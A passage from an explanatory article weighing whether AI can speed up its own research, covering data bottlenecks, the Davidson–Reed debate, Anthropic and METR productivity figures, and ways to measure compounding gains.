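Davidson expects AI researchers to find learning methods that need much less data, since people manage with so little. A teenager, for example, can learn to drive in about 20 hours. AI companies have also raised their spending on outside data to billions of dollars a year, and he expects them to keep buying the data they need.

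Reed replies that much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Nobody has recorded what experienced people know about running large computing clusters or making chips. He thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, collecting enough recordings would take months, and the first attempt to learn from them would fail. Delays like these could lengthen a takeoff by several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, already finds it hard to hire enough experts, and warns that rushing the work produces "slop".

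The driving example supports Davidson's argument less than it seems to, because the teenager already has years of experience of seeing and moving. It shows what an agent can do with a good prior, but the agent would still have to learn that prior from other data. Money can pay for more recordings and more of experts' time, but it can't produce the results of a ten-year study in one year.

This bottleneck matters less for AI research than for medicine, because an agent can test a change to a training program quickly and measure the result. Reed thinks it still applies, since research judgment and skill at coordinating many projects also come from experience. If only the easily tested parts of research speed up, AI could get much better at optimizing its own code while improving slowly at everything else. Cunningham's team thinks this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than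 a general one.

### What the laboratories report

Most evidence about how much AI already speeds up AI research comes from the companies themselves. Chan's and Cunningham's papers collect these figures:

| Measure | Who measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI | Anthropic | From a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision | Anthropic | From 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August |
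| Code merged per engineer per day | Anthropic | About 8 times as many lines in mid-2026 as in 2024 |
| Productivity gain from AI | Anthropic's staff, estimating their own | About 4 times |
| Productivity gain from AI | Technical workers surveyed by METR | 1.4 to 2 times |

None of these figures measures how fast AI is improving. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of its work AI had led, and lines of code vary widely in value. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and left the rest unchanged, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be larger, because AI also assists with work that people lead.

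The closest thing to a measure of pace is METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's internal capability index is rising. That rate has not quite doubled since October 2025, much less than the eightfold rise in code.

Even a lasting increase in the pace of progress wouldn't prove that the gains compound, because research staff and computing power are growing too. The leading companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI computing power is growing about 3.3-fold a year. To separate the effect of better AI from that of these inputs, Cunningham and his co-authors would ideally give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute. They suggest a cheaper alternative, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.
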